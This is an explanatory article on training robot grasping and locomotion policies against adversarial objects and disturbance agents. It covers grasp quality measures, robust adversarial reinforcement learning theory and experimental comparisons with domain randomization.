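# Training Robots to Grasp with Adversarial Objects and Adversarial Agents

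## How robots learn to grasp and what an adversary adds

Robotic grasping means picking up an object with a mechanical hand and keeping hold of it. Engineers can program each grasp in advance when a robot handles a few known parts, but a robot that must pick up unfamiliar objects needs a general rule, called a policy, that turns sensor readings into hand movements. Over the past decade, robots have mostly learned their policies from large numbers of practice attempts.

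Adversarial training deliberately makes grasping practice harder by adding an adversary that can make attempts fail. The adversary can be a second robot arm, a person, a simulated force or a program that generates awkward objects. The policy being trained, called the protagonist, learns from the results. Researchers hope this produces a firmer grip in ordinary use, but the policy may learn only to beat the one adversary it trained against.

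### Two fingers and where to put them

Most of this research uses a parallel-jaw gripper, which has two flat fingers that slide towards each other like the jaws of a vice. *Supersizing Self-supervision* (Pinto and Gupta, 2015), an early large experiment, used a Baxter robot whose jaws opened to 75 mm and closed only to 37 mm, so very thin objects slipped between them.

In a planar grasp, the gripper comes straight down onto a table, so three numbers are enough to describe it: the position (x, y) of the grasp point and the angle θ of the jaws. The two fingers are interchangeable, so half a turn covers every angle. Pinto and Gupta divided the half turn into 18 steps of 10 degrees and trained a neural network to estimate the chance of success at each step for a small patch of the camera image. *RAGrasp* (2026) still uses position and angle, and adds the width between the jaws.

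*Zero-Shot Grasping from Local Surface Geometry* (Jayakumar, Haden and colleagues, 2026) uses three geometric conditions to determine whether a grasp at a pair of contact points will hold. The patches of surface at the two points must be a distance apart that the jaws can span, they must be nearly parallel, and their centres must roughly line up along the direction in which the jaws close. In the training examples generated for the paper, graspable patches tilt by no more than about 8 degrees relative to each other, and a tilt above 30 degrees makes a pair ungraspable.

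Because of friction, the faces need not be perfectly parallel. A finger that presses on a surface with force N can also resist a sideways force of up to μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The total force can lean away from the perpendicular by up to arctan μ, and the permitted directions form the friction cone. In an antipodal grasp, the line between the two opposing contacts lies inside both cones, so friction can hold the object. Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Dex-Net 2.0*, set μ to 0.6 when they sampled such grasps, which gives a cone that extends about 31 degrees to each side of the perpendicular. A box held by opposite faces easily meets this condition, but a ball held well above its equator does not, because its surface slopes too steeply there and it slips down out of the fingers.

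### How firmly a grasp holds

Gravity, knocks and sudden arm movements all disturb a lifted object. Each disturbance combines a force with a torque, or turning force. This pair is called a wrench and has six components in three dimensions. A grasp has force closure if the fingers can resist wrenches in every direction. Roa and Suárez (2014), in *Grasp quality measures*, point out that force closure alone doesn't account for the size of the disturbance, so the fingers might have to squeeze very hard to resist a slight push.

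The most widely used remedy is the Ferrari–Canny measure. The calculation first fixes the total force that the fingers may apply, usually at 1. It then replaces each friction cone by a pyramid with a few edges and works out the wrench that a unit force along each edge would produce on the object. The smallest convex region that contains all these wrenches, P, holds everything the fingers can do within their budget. The score is the distance from the origin to the nearest point on the boundary of P:

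$$Q = \min_{\omega \in \partial P} \lVert \omega \rVert$$

The same number is the radius of the largest ball, centred on the origin, that fits inside P. It measures the strength of the grasp in its weakest direction, so a grasp that withstands hard pushes from every side but gives way to a weak twist gets a low score.

The measure therefore already assumes the worst case, even without learning. In the model, an opponent of fixed strength that can choose any direction can dislodge exactly the grasps whose score is below that strength. A physical adversary is a rough, partial version of this opponent, limited to the pushes, pulls or shakes its hardware can deliver.

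The score has weaknesses as a guide to everyday grasping. Forces and torques have different units, so someone has to choose how to weigh them against each other. The score also depends on the point about which the torques are computed, and the natural choice, the centre of mass, is often unknown for a real object. Two hard point contacts can never resist a twist about the line joining them, so analysts of two-finger grasps usually model the fingertips as soft. Roa and Suárez add that the ball treats every direction of disturbance as equally likely, whereas a robot lifting a cup mostly has to resist gravity.

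Errors in sensing and control matter too. An error in the hand's position can move or remove contacts, and an error in the assumed friction changes the loads that the contacts can bear (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026, *graspit-py*). Mahler and colleagues therefore averaged each grasp's quality over many random errors of both kinds, and called a grasp good only if the average passed a threshold.

### Learning from attempts, and labels that flatter

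A robot can also learn to grasp by trial and error, without analyzing the mechanics. In self-supervised learning, a sensor instead of a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Pinto and Gupta's robot moved its hand to 25 cm above a cluttered table, picked a random point and a random angle, lowered the hand, closed its fingers and raised them 20 cm. The label came from a reading of the gripper's force sensor. The robot made about 50,000 attempts in 700 hours, on 150 objects. Random grasps succeeded 8% of the time. When the partly trained network chose the grasps, the rate rose to 38%.

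The success label in the earlier experiment is weak because it records only that something was between the fingers shortly after the lift. A bottle pinched by the edge of its cap, swinging and about to fall, gets the same label as a bottle held firmly round the middle, so training does not favor the second grasp. Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) made this criticism in *Supervision via Competition* and proposed adding an adversary that shakes the object or tries to snatch it once the robot has picked it up. If the object comes loose, the grasp no longer counts as a full success. On this argument, the adversary helps mainly by making the test of a grasp stricter, and the robot should grasp better even when nobody is trying to take the object away.

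A test can be stricter without being adversarial. Mahler and colleagues counted a grasp in their physical tests as a success only if the gripper still held the object after lifting, carrying and shaking it. The shaking was a fixed routine, not one chosen to exploit a particular policy's weak points. The same paper describes eight of its test objects as having "adversarial geometry", meaning smooth curves and narrow places to grip, but these shapes were not adapted to the policy either. In this field "adversarial" can simply mean "difficult", so readers have to check whether a study actually used an opponent.

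### Practice in simulation

Running a robot for 700 hours is slow, so much of the field now trains on simulated grasps. Mahler and colleagues trained a network on 6.7 million synthetic examples, labelled using the mechanics described above. On ten household objects that were not in the training data, the network's grasps succeeded in 80% of 50 real trials. A network of the same design trained on 400 physical attempts with other objects reached 68%. The margins of error overlap, and 400 attempts is very few, so the result supports the convenience of synthetic data more than its superiority. The scale remains similar in recent work such as *Adaptive Vision-Language Grasping via Composable Foundation Priors and Generalizable Grasp Synthesis* (2026), which describes 4.4 million simulated trial-and-error grasps across three robotic hands.

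Simulators only approximate the real world. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish the reality gap (the difference between the simulated and real environments) from the performance gap (the difference in how well one policy does in each). Contact is among the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure and alternate between sticking and slipping, while simulators often assume point contacts and simplified friction. A policy may do very well in simulation by exploiting such errors and then let objects slip in reality. A simulated adversary can exploit the same errors by finding a push or a shape that defeats the protagonist only because the simulated friction is wrong. Training against that adversary would then prepare the policy for a danger that does not exist in reality.

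The most common defence is domain randomization, which means training in simulation while varying shapes, masses, friction or forces at random, with no adversary choosing them. If the variation is wide enough, the real world may fall within it. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes an early example that trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp them. The method protects only against variation that someone thought to include. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) applies this limit even to automatic versions, which widen the ranges as the policy improves.

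Another way to control the practice is a curriculum, a deliberate choice or ordering of training examples, often by difficulty. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines it as a sequence of probability distributions over tasks, one for each stage of training. A gripper might start with well-placed boxes and move on to clutter and odd shapes. The textbook-style *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to perform well on the training schedule but forget simpler behaviour or fail in the conditions it was meant for.

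An adversary can act as an automatic curriculum, since its examples get harder as the protagonist gets better. The earlier warning applies here too. The adversary may also settle on impossible cases, such as objects that two fingers cannot grasp or pulls that no grip could withstand, and the protagonist then learns nothing.

He and Xu also compare the adversary with randomization. Ordinary randomization improves a policy's average result across varied conditions, while methods such as robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a learned opponent applies destabilising forces, concentrate on the worst conditions. They judge that this caution helps when the target conditions are unknown and failure is expensive, and "wastes performance otherwise". This is in tension with what Pinto and colleagues hoped their adversary would achieve. Preparing for the worst may reduce a policy's success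 in ordinary conditions, while training on more accurate labels should increase it. Both effects could occur in the same experiment.

### Before the grasp and after it

An adversary can intervene at two points. Before the grasp, it can change the object's shape, for example by curving a flat side or narrowing the places where two fingers could face each other. The grasping robot then has to find a good grip where few exist. *EGAD! an Evolved Grasping Analysis Dataset* (Morrison, Corke and Leitner, 2020), a collection of more than 2,000 evolved shapes, belongs in this category, although it aims to cover the full range from easy to hard.

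After the grasp, the adversary can shake, pull or push the held object. This leaves the object's shape unchanged and tests how much the grip can withstand. Such an adversary can act only once the protagonist has picked something up, so it cannot directly teach a policy to find objects it misses altogether. A shape adversary can, but if the grasp is tested only with a gentle lift, an object that stays in the fingers may still have been close to falling. Success against one kind of adversary is therefore weak evidence of success against the other.

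### Three ways to count success

Undisturbed success, the closest of the three measures to ordinary use, is the share of attempts in which the robot grasps and lifts an object with no adversary present. Same-adversary robustness is success against the kind of adversary used in training. Held-out robustness is success against kinds of disturbances or adversarial shapes not used in training.

Suppose a robot practises against an adversary that always shakes the held object along the length of the table. The policy learns to turn the jaws so that they close along that same line, and a solid finger, rather than friction, takes the force of each shake. The robot lifts 80 objects in 100 attempts both before and after this training. When the adversary shakes the objects, the robot now keeps hold of 75 in 100 instead of 50, so its same-adversary robustness has risen by half. The training doesn't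 help it withstand other disturbances, such as a downward tug. It still keeps hold of 40 in 100 objects when someone tugs them downwards, because friction has to resist that force whichever way the jaws are turned.

Do real results look like this invented one? Adversarial training might raise undisturbed success and held-out robustness, or mainly same-adversary robustness. Finding out requires a fair comparison, because a policy that has met an adversary has usually also had extra practice and more varied conditions. A policy given the same amount of extra practice with random shapes or random forces might have improved just as much.

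## The theory of training against an adversary

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) makes the main theoretical case for adversarial training. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The method, called RARL, adds a second policy that learns to push the robot off course. The paper's robots were simulated walkers, hoppers and swimmers rather than grippers, but the mathematics does not depend on the robot's body.

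### A game with opposite rewards

RARL treats training as a two-player zero-sum Markov game. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the players' present actions. At each time step t, both players observe the state s, which for a gripper might hold the positions and speeds of the fingers and the object. The protagonist chooses an action a¹ using its policy μ, and the adversary chooses an action a² using its policy ν. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward r. The protagonist receives r and the adversary receives −r. Over a whole attempt of T steps, the protagonist can expect to collect

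$$R^1(\mu,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right]$$

The protagonist tries to make this number large and the adversary tries to make it small, which gives the minimax objective:

$$R^{1*} = \max_{\mu}\min_{\nu} R^1(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\nu}\max_{\mu} R^1(\mu,\nu)$$

In the first expression, the protagonist commits to a policy and the adversary responds with the policy that hurts the protagonist most. In the second, the adversary commits first. The two expressions have the same value in this game, and the policies that achieve it form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

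If the protagonist plays its equilibrium strategy, no adversary that the game allows can push its expected reward below R¹*. Doing nothing is usually one of the adversary's options, so the same bound applies to undisturbed attempts. The reward in those attempts may still be lower than ordinary training would have achieved, and the bound holds only for the simulator's physics.

The two players don't need the same abilities. Pinto and colleagues aimed the adversary's forces at weak points, such as the feet of a walking robot, and note that a simulated adversary could change the friction during an attempt.

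### The training loop

Solving the game exactly takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible actions. RARL approximates the solution by training the players in turns:

1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of attempts with both players active, adjust the protagonist to raise its reward, and repeat this a set number of times.
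3. Freeze the protagonist. Run further batches and adjust the adversary to lower the protagonist's reward.
4. Return to step 2 and continue until the policies settle.

Freezing one player turns each phase into an ordinary learning problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that a learner may treat other agents as part of its environment while they stay fixed, but not once they are all learning at the same time. The adversary must also be trained in turn, because a protagonist that always met the same fixed adversary could just learn that adversary's habits.

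The designer sets the adversary's strength by limiting the force it can apply. With a limit of zero, RARL becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. If the limit is too high, the adversary can prevent the protagonist from ever succeeding.

### Modelling errors as extra forces

Why should learning to resist pushes prepare a robot for anything else? Suppose a simulator predicts that the state x will become f(x, u) after the command u. The real robot ends up somewhere slightly different, and engineers can write the difference as a disturbance w:

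$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t) + w_t$$

The equation holds whatever caused the error, so a policy that copes with every disturbance up to a certain size also copes with every modelling error up to that size, including errors nobody anticipated. This reasoning comes from H-infinity control, in which engineers design controllers to limit the effect of the worst possible disturbance. Pinto and colleagues give the example of unexpectedly high friction, which acts like an extra force against the direction of motion. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) likewise treats a robot that is heavier than expected as one with an adversary pushing against it.

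Some simulation errors in grasping act much like an added force. If a simulated cup weighs 400 g and the real one weighs 500 g, the missing 100 g act like a steady downward pull of about 1 newton while the gripper holds the cup still. A protagonist trained against downward pulls of that size has already practiced for this error. Friction errors can act the same way. A gripper that squeezes with 10 newtons can resist 12 newtons of sliding force across its two fingers if the coefficient of friction is 0.6, but only 8 newtons if it is 0.4. In simulation, a 4-newton pull along the fingertips would use up the same amount of resistance.

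An adversary that pulls on an object already in the hand cannot reproduce the mistakes a policy makes when it misperceives the object's shape. If the camera image hides the taper on the far side of a bottle, the policy chooses a grasp for the wrong shape, and one finger slides off or closes on air. In the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) separate adversaries that alter what a policy observes from adversaries that alter how the environment behaves. Misperceived shapes call for the first kind, whereas a force adversary is the second kind.

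Where the adversary acts also limits the disturbances it can create. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) used adversaries that add their actions to the robot's own motor commands, and they note that these adversaries cannot represent large changes in the mass or friction of the joints. On a gripper, such an adversary could loosen the fingers but not pull on the object.

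### The worst cases

Pinto and colleagues have a second argument, which concerns the attempts that a policy learns from. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward, so a policy can score well and still fail badly in rare conditions. A more cautious target is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result over the worst share α of cases. If ρ is the reward that a policy earns under one set of conditions and Q_α is the value that marks off the worst share α, the target is

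$$\rho_{RC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho \mid \rho \le Q_\alpha(\rho)\right]$$

When α is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks, it approaches the single worst case. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find the worst cases because most of the samples are wasted. An adversary trained to lower the reward produces bad cases directly. Pinto and colleagues argue that the limit on the adversary's force serves the same purpose as α, since a stronger adversary concentrates training on worse cases.

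This is an analogy and not a theorem. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved an exact version for a different sort of adversary, one that changes the probabilities of random events. It multiplies the probability of each step by a factor δ, and the product of these factors over a whole sequence of events may not exceed a budget η. If C is the total cost of an attempt, then

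$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(C) = \sup_{\delta_1\cdots\delta_T \le \eta} \mathbb{E}_{\delta}[C]$$

In words, the average over the worst 1/η of cases equals the ordinary average against the worst adversary with budget η.

A force limit differs from a budget that covers the entire attempt. An adversary that uses up its budget early has none left, whereas one with a limit of 5 newtons can pull that hard at every step. Chow and colleagues consider models in which the worst can happen at every step very conservative. The match is closer for another measure of risk, exponential utility, which gives disproportionate weight to bad outcomes. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* relies on the equivalence between the best policy under this measure and the equilibrium policy of a game against a hypothetical adversary.

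### Two grasps and three ways to train

An invented example shows what the objective rewards. A robot can hold a long object with grasp A or grasp B, and both hold if nobody pulls on the object. The table gives the share of pulls that each grasp withstands.

| Grasp | Lengthwise pulls | Sideways pulls | Equal mix | Worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100% | 65% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

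When the robot trains against random pulls, with both directions equally likely, it learns grasp A, which holds 65% of the time, compared with 60% for grasp B. An adversary that can choose the direction always pulls lengthwise against A. A then holds only 30% of the time, so the robot learns B instead.

Now suppose the adversary's hardware allows only sideways pulls. Grasp A never fails against it, so the robot learns A and finishes training with perfect same-adversary robustness. It then drops the object in 70% of lengthwise pulls.

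Whether the free adversary has helped depends on how often the robot meets lengthwise pulls in use. Grasp A is better if fewer than four in seven pulls (about 57%) are lengthwise. With an equal mix, the adversarially trained robot does 5 percentage points worse than it would with grasp A, which is the wasted performance that He and Xu warn about. If every pull is lengthwise, it does 30 points better.

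The result of Chow and colleagues can be checked with the same numbers. An adversary that may double any probability can raise the chance of a lengthwise pull from 50% to 100%. Grasp A then scores 30%, which is its average over the worst half of the cases. If the adversary may multiply probabilities by at most 8/7, it can raise the chance only to 57%, and the two grasps tie.

Both grasps succeed whenever nobody pulls, so all three kinds of training lead to the same success rate without a disturbance. Theory alone gives no reason to expect a gain in that rate. Any gain would have to come from another effect, such as the stricter test of a grasp that Pinto, Davidson and Gupta proposed.

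### Overfitting to one adversary

The guarantee applies at the equilibrium, which alternating training may never reach. Suppose the robot can also use a grasp C that holds against 100% of lengthwise pulls and 30% of sideways pulls, the reverse of A. If the robot starts with A, the adversary learns to pull lengthwise, and the robot switches to C, its best grasp against those pulls. The adversary then switches to sideways pulls, the robot returns to A, and the cycle repeats. The robot never settles on B, and whenever training stops, it has a grasp that fails against 70% of pulls in one direction.

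A robot that chose between A and C at random would hold the object against 65% of pulls in either direction, which beats B. Tessler and colleagues proved that when an adversary adds limited disturbances to a robot's actions, the best robust policy may have to be random. In grasping, though, the benefit of randomizing depends on whether the adversary can observe which grasp the robot chose. A second arm that tugs at a held object can, so it can pull A lengthwise and C sideways, which makes B the best choice again.

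Vinitsky and colleagues describe a similar problem with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the same side in a given situation, the robot learns to lean into the wind and may become unstable once the wind stops. Adding random noise to the adversary's policy doesn't help much, because a little noise leaves the direction predictable and a lot makes the gusts cancel out on average. Either way, the robot doesn't learn to prepare for a strong, steady wind that could come from either side. In the team's simulations, policies that did well against the adversary they trained with did much worse against adversaries from other training runs.

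### Adversaries that are too strong

An adversary that always wins also stops the protagonist from learning, because every grasp then earns the same reward. In the earlier friction example, any pull of more than 12 newtons along the fingertips has this effect.

The adversary often has the easier task. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* points out that when a system is hard to stabilize, learning to upset it is easier than learning to control it, and warns that an adversary of unsuitable strength can reduce robustness. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found this pattern in a simulated walker, which spent much of its training slumped and barely moving. They then penalized the adversary for attacking when the robot was already close to falling.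 An equivalent rule for a gripper would penalize the adversary for attacking once the object starts to slip.

### Instability in a problem with one variable

Even with a reasonable force limit, taking turns can go wrong. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method on linear-quadratic systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the players' actions, and the cost depends on the squares of these quantities. They are among the simplest and best understood problems in control. One of the examples has a single number x as its state:

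$$x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t - 0.45u_t - 0.15w_t$$

If both players do nothing, x grows 2.7-fold at every step. The protagonist's policy is u = −Kx and the adversary's is w = −Lx, so each step multiplies x by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The system is stable only if this factor lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose training starts with K = −4.6 and an inactive adversary. The factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. If we then freeze the protagonist and train the adversary, the protagonist's cost rises with L and becomes infinite as L approaches 2.47, where the factor reaches 1. The adversary therefore has no best policy, and its training drives the system into instability.

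A starting value of K = −6.6 avoids this problem, because the adversary's training settles at L = −2.56. But another problem arises when the protagonist trains against the frozen adversary. The adversary's effort adds to its own cost and, because the game is zero-sum, reduces the protagonist's cost by the same amount. The adversary pushes harder as x grows, so the protagonist can lower its cost without limit by moving the system towards instability, where the adversary's effort becomes enormous. Training each player thoroughly before switching makes this failure more likely.

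Zhang and colleagues also found a procedure that converges. At each step, it trains the adversary to its best response against the current protagonist policy, then changes the protagonist slightly. The starting policy must pass an H-infinity test, which requires the system's response to be smaller than the disturbance on a suitable scale. They proved that every later policy then also passes and that the procedure reaches the equilibrium. The proof covers only linear-quadratic systems, and *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2026) still describes the convergence of RARL as understood in that setting. Grasping is far from linear because forces change abruptly when a finger touches an object or starts to slip.

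### Several adversaries, or one that moves second

Vinitsky and colleagues' remedy for overfitting is to train against a population of adversaries. Each adversary starts from different random parameters. At the beginning of every attempt, the algorithm picks one of them at random, and that adversary later learns only from the attempts in which it took part. With n adversaries whose policies have parameters φ₁ to φₙ, and a protagonist with parameters θ, the objective is

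$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\phi_1,\ldots,\phi_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\theta,\phi_i)$$

where R is the protagonist's expected reward against one adversary. If the walking robot learns to lean into a north wind, another adversary can gain by blowing from the south, and the robot eventually has to prepare for both. Nothing in the objective forces the adversaries to differ, however, and for a fixed amount of practice a larger population leaves each one with fewer attempts to learn from. Vinitsky and colleagues found that populations improved robustness in simulation, but they say that they lack a convincing theoretical explanation.

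In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) change the order of play instead. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. They make the protagonist the leader because, in practice, engineers fix a policy before it faces real conditions. The order matters when neural networks represent the policies, because the two sides of the minimax equation may then differ.

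The protagonist's update also takes the adversary's likely response into account. If f is the protagonist's expected reward, θ and ψ are the parameters of the protagonist and the adversary, and r\*(θ) is the adversary's best response, the protagonist follows the gradient

$$\frac{df}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + \frac{dr^*(\theta)}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \psi}$$

Plain alternating training uses only the first term, so it treats the adversary as fixed. In the example with three grasps, a robot using grasp A against lengthwise pulls would switch to C, which currently succeeds 100% of the time. A robot that anticipates the adversary's response would choose B, because the adversary would answer C with sideways pulls and C would then succeed 30% of the time.

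Huang and colleagues also change the adversary's goal so that it avoids impossible tasks. A third policy, the oracle, trains in the conditions that the adversary has created and estimates V\*, the best reward that anyone could earn there. The adversary then maximizes

$$\alpha\,(-R) + (1-\alpha)\,V^*$$

Here α is a weight, unrelated to the α in CVaR. At α = 1 the adversary is the purely hostile one from RARL. At α = 0.5 it maximizes the protagonist's regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the protagonist earns. A lengthwise pull against grasp A produces regret if a better grasp is available, but a pull that no grasp could withstand produces none, because the oracle fails too.

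With these changes, the update needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks, and the oracle must also be trained. Training is guaranteed to converge only to a local solution, and only under conditions that a real task may not meet. An adversary with α below 1 does not search for the worst case, so the original minimax guarantee no longer holds.

Neither remedy gives an adversary new abilities. If the adversaries can only pull sideways, the robot still learns grasp A, whether it trains against a population of ten or a single follower.

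## Evidence from other robot tasks

Much of the evidence on adversarial training comes from simulated robots that walk, hop or balance a pole. Researchers can train dozens of policies for these tasks cheaply. Vinitsky and colleagues estimate that repeating all the experiments in their 2020 paper would cost about 100 dollars in rented computing time.

Researchers score policies on these tasks by total reward, which a walking robot earns mostly by moving forward without falling. The three measures of success still apply. For example, a held-out test can give the robot a heavier body.

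### The first results, from 2017

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL, in which protagonist and adversary learn in turns, on five standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In the easiest, the robot balances a pole on a moving cart. The others use simplified robots that move in a plane: a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, a three-link Swimmer, a one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. The adversary pushed at points the researchers chose, such as the Hopper's foot. For comparison, the team also trained policies with the same learning algorithm but no adversary. They trained 50 policies for each task and method, each from a different random start.

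In tests without a disturbance, training with an adversary raised the best policy's reward from 5,093 to 5,444 (7%) on HalfCheetah and from 5,418 to 5,854 (8%) on Walker2d. The best policy's reward barely changed on Swimmer (358 without the adversary, 354 with it) or Hopper (3,614 and 3,590), and was 1,000 either way on the pole-balancing task. The average reward over all 50 policies was higher with the adversary on all four harder tasks. Since the best Swimmer and Hopper policies did not improve, the adversary probably raised the average on those tasks by making poor training runs rarer.

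The team then froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies kept more of their reward, but the new adversary was of the same kind as the one used in training, so the test measured robustness only to that kind of adversary.

In a held-out test, the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction. When the friction changed, the ordinary policies lost much of their reward, and the RARL policies lost less. The friction test may have been less novel for the Hopper, because its adversary had learned to push against gravity while the foot was on the ground, which reduces friction.

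The main weakness of the 2017 experiments is that the ordinary policies used for comparison were trained in a simulation that never varied. Random pushes or random masses might therefore have produced the same gains.

### One adversary or several

Vinitsky and colleagues trained policies for Hopper, Half-Cheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant with no adversary, one adversary, or a population of three or five. For comparison, they also trained policies with domain randomization, which varied mass and friction. The adversaries could change the robot's motor commands by up to a quarter of the maximum.

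The team used two sets of tests. The first was a grid of masses and friction levels. On Hopper, both ranged from 70% to 130% of normal. On the other two robots, mass ranged from 50% to 150% and friction from 10% to 90%. Domain randomization had an advantage because its training used exactly these ranges. The second set contained eight new tasks in which some body parts had the highest friction in the range and the rest had the lowest. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs.

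| Robot and test | No adversary | One adversary | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, grid | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, mixed friction | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah, grid | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-Cheetah, mixed friction | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, grid | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
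| Ant, mixed friction | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

A single adversary did not help consistently. It nearly doubled the Hopper's reward in the mixed-friction tests but lowered it by 7% on the grid, and it made almost no difference to Half-Cheetah. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL did better in 2017 because Pinto's team had placed the adversary's forces carefully by hand.

Training against a population of adversaries worked clearly better than training against a single adversary on Hopper and Half-Cheetah, but on Ant the differences were about 2% or less. In the mixed-friction tests, Hopper's results improved with up to three adversaries and then generally declined as more were added.

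The single-adversary policies did badly against adversaries from other training runs, even though all the adversaries had the same powers. Policies trained against three adversaries mostly kept their reward in the same test. Weak adversaries could produce the same pattern, because any policy can do well against them. The authors acknowledge this and point to the better results under changed mass and friction as evidence of real robustness. That evidence is good for Hopper and Half-Cheetah but weak for Ant.

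Domain randomization had the highest score on Hopper and Ant, including in the mixed-friction tests, even though it had not trained on mixed friction either. On Half-Cheetah, it did about a third worse than training with no variation. The policy had learned to run well on very slippery ground but not on the rest of the range. When the team changed the friction range from 10–90% to 50–150%, domain randomization became the best method. Its performance therefore depended heavily on a range that a person had to choose, which was not necessary with the adversaries.

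These averages say little about undisturbed performance. For Half-Cheetah and Ant, the grid does not even include normal friction.

### Other comparisons with random variation

*RRLS* (2024), a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, compares RARL with domain randomization and with TD3, an ordinary learning algorithm. In the worst conditions tested, RARL did better than TD3 but worse than domain randomization on every task except HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Averaged across all conditions, RARL scored below TD3 on most tasks, which is the kind of waste that He and Xu warn about.

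The worst-case results in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) are less favourable to RARL, which scored below domain randomization even on HalfCheetah (−0.70 against 2.12 in one version of the task) and Hopper (3.34 against 4.68). Some of the gap may come from the learning algorithms, because domain randomization ran on TD3 while RARL ran on DDPG, an older algorithm that TD3 was designed to improve on. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library, offers both methods on the same learning algorithm, so researchers can now compare them without this difference.

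### Restraining the adversary

A simulated driving task shows that an unrestrained adversary can badly damage training. Huang and colleagues trained a car to merge from a ramp onto a highway while an adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. A purely hostile adversary quickly learned to block the lane. After about 20 rounds of training, the first car just drove to the end of the ramp and earned the lowest possible reward, even in tests without the adversary. Its performance never recovered.

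The researchers then switched to rewarding the adversary for the protagonist's regret. Blocking the lane no longer earned the adversary a reward, because no driver could have merged. The protagonist learned to cross quickly to the far lane, and in later tests it handled a wide range of aggressiveness from the other car. Policies trained with no adversary did poorly in those tests because the other car had never created danger during training.

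Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, restrain the adversary in a different way. Their method, CoDRA, makes it maximize the protagonist's cost relative to the force it uses:

$$J = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k}\gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k}\gamma^k \lVert w_k\rVert^2\right]}$$

Here c is the cost at each step (for example, the pole's tilt), w is the adversary's push, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If the adversary doubles every push, the denominator quadruples, so this helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. The protagonist still tries only to reduce its cost.

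Lee and Lee tested the method on two simulated tasks, one with a single pole on a cart and one with two poles joined end to end. They trained 20 policies per method and removed the adversary for all the tests. In some tests they applied a steady sideways push, and in others they changed the masses of the moving parts.

On the double-pole task, CoDRA improved performance even without disturbances, reducing the average cost to 0.08, about a thirtieth of the cost after ordinary training. Under a steady push of 4, within the adversary's training limit of 5, its policies dropped the poles in 8% of attempts. The five main comparison methods, which included RARL and domain randomization, failed in 54% to 100% of attempts.

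CoDRA lost most of this advantage at a push of 6, which was beyond the training limit. Its policies failed in 78% of attempts, compared with at least 87% for the other methods. Its cost was 7.29 against RARL's 8.01, a difference that was only marginally significant. Robustness therefore extended only slightly beyond the forces used in training.

In the tests with changed masses, CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations. In the ninth, with a heavy upper pole and a light lower one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the best method.

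As a further control, Lee and Lee trained policies with a fresh random sideways force at every step. On the double pole, these policies did better than all the other comparison methods when tested with no push and with pushes of up to 2. CoDRA still did clearly better in these tests (a cost of 0.62 against 2.54 at a push of 2), but its average advantage over random pushes across the nine mass combinations was too small to distinguish from chance. The control may also understate what random forces can do, because pushes that change at every step partly cancel out, whereas the test pushes were steady. Training with a random push that lasted for a whole attempt would have been a stronger comparison.

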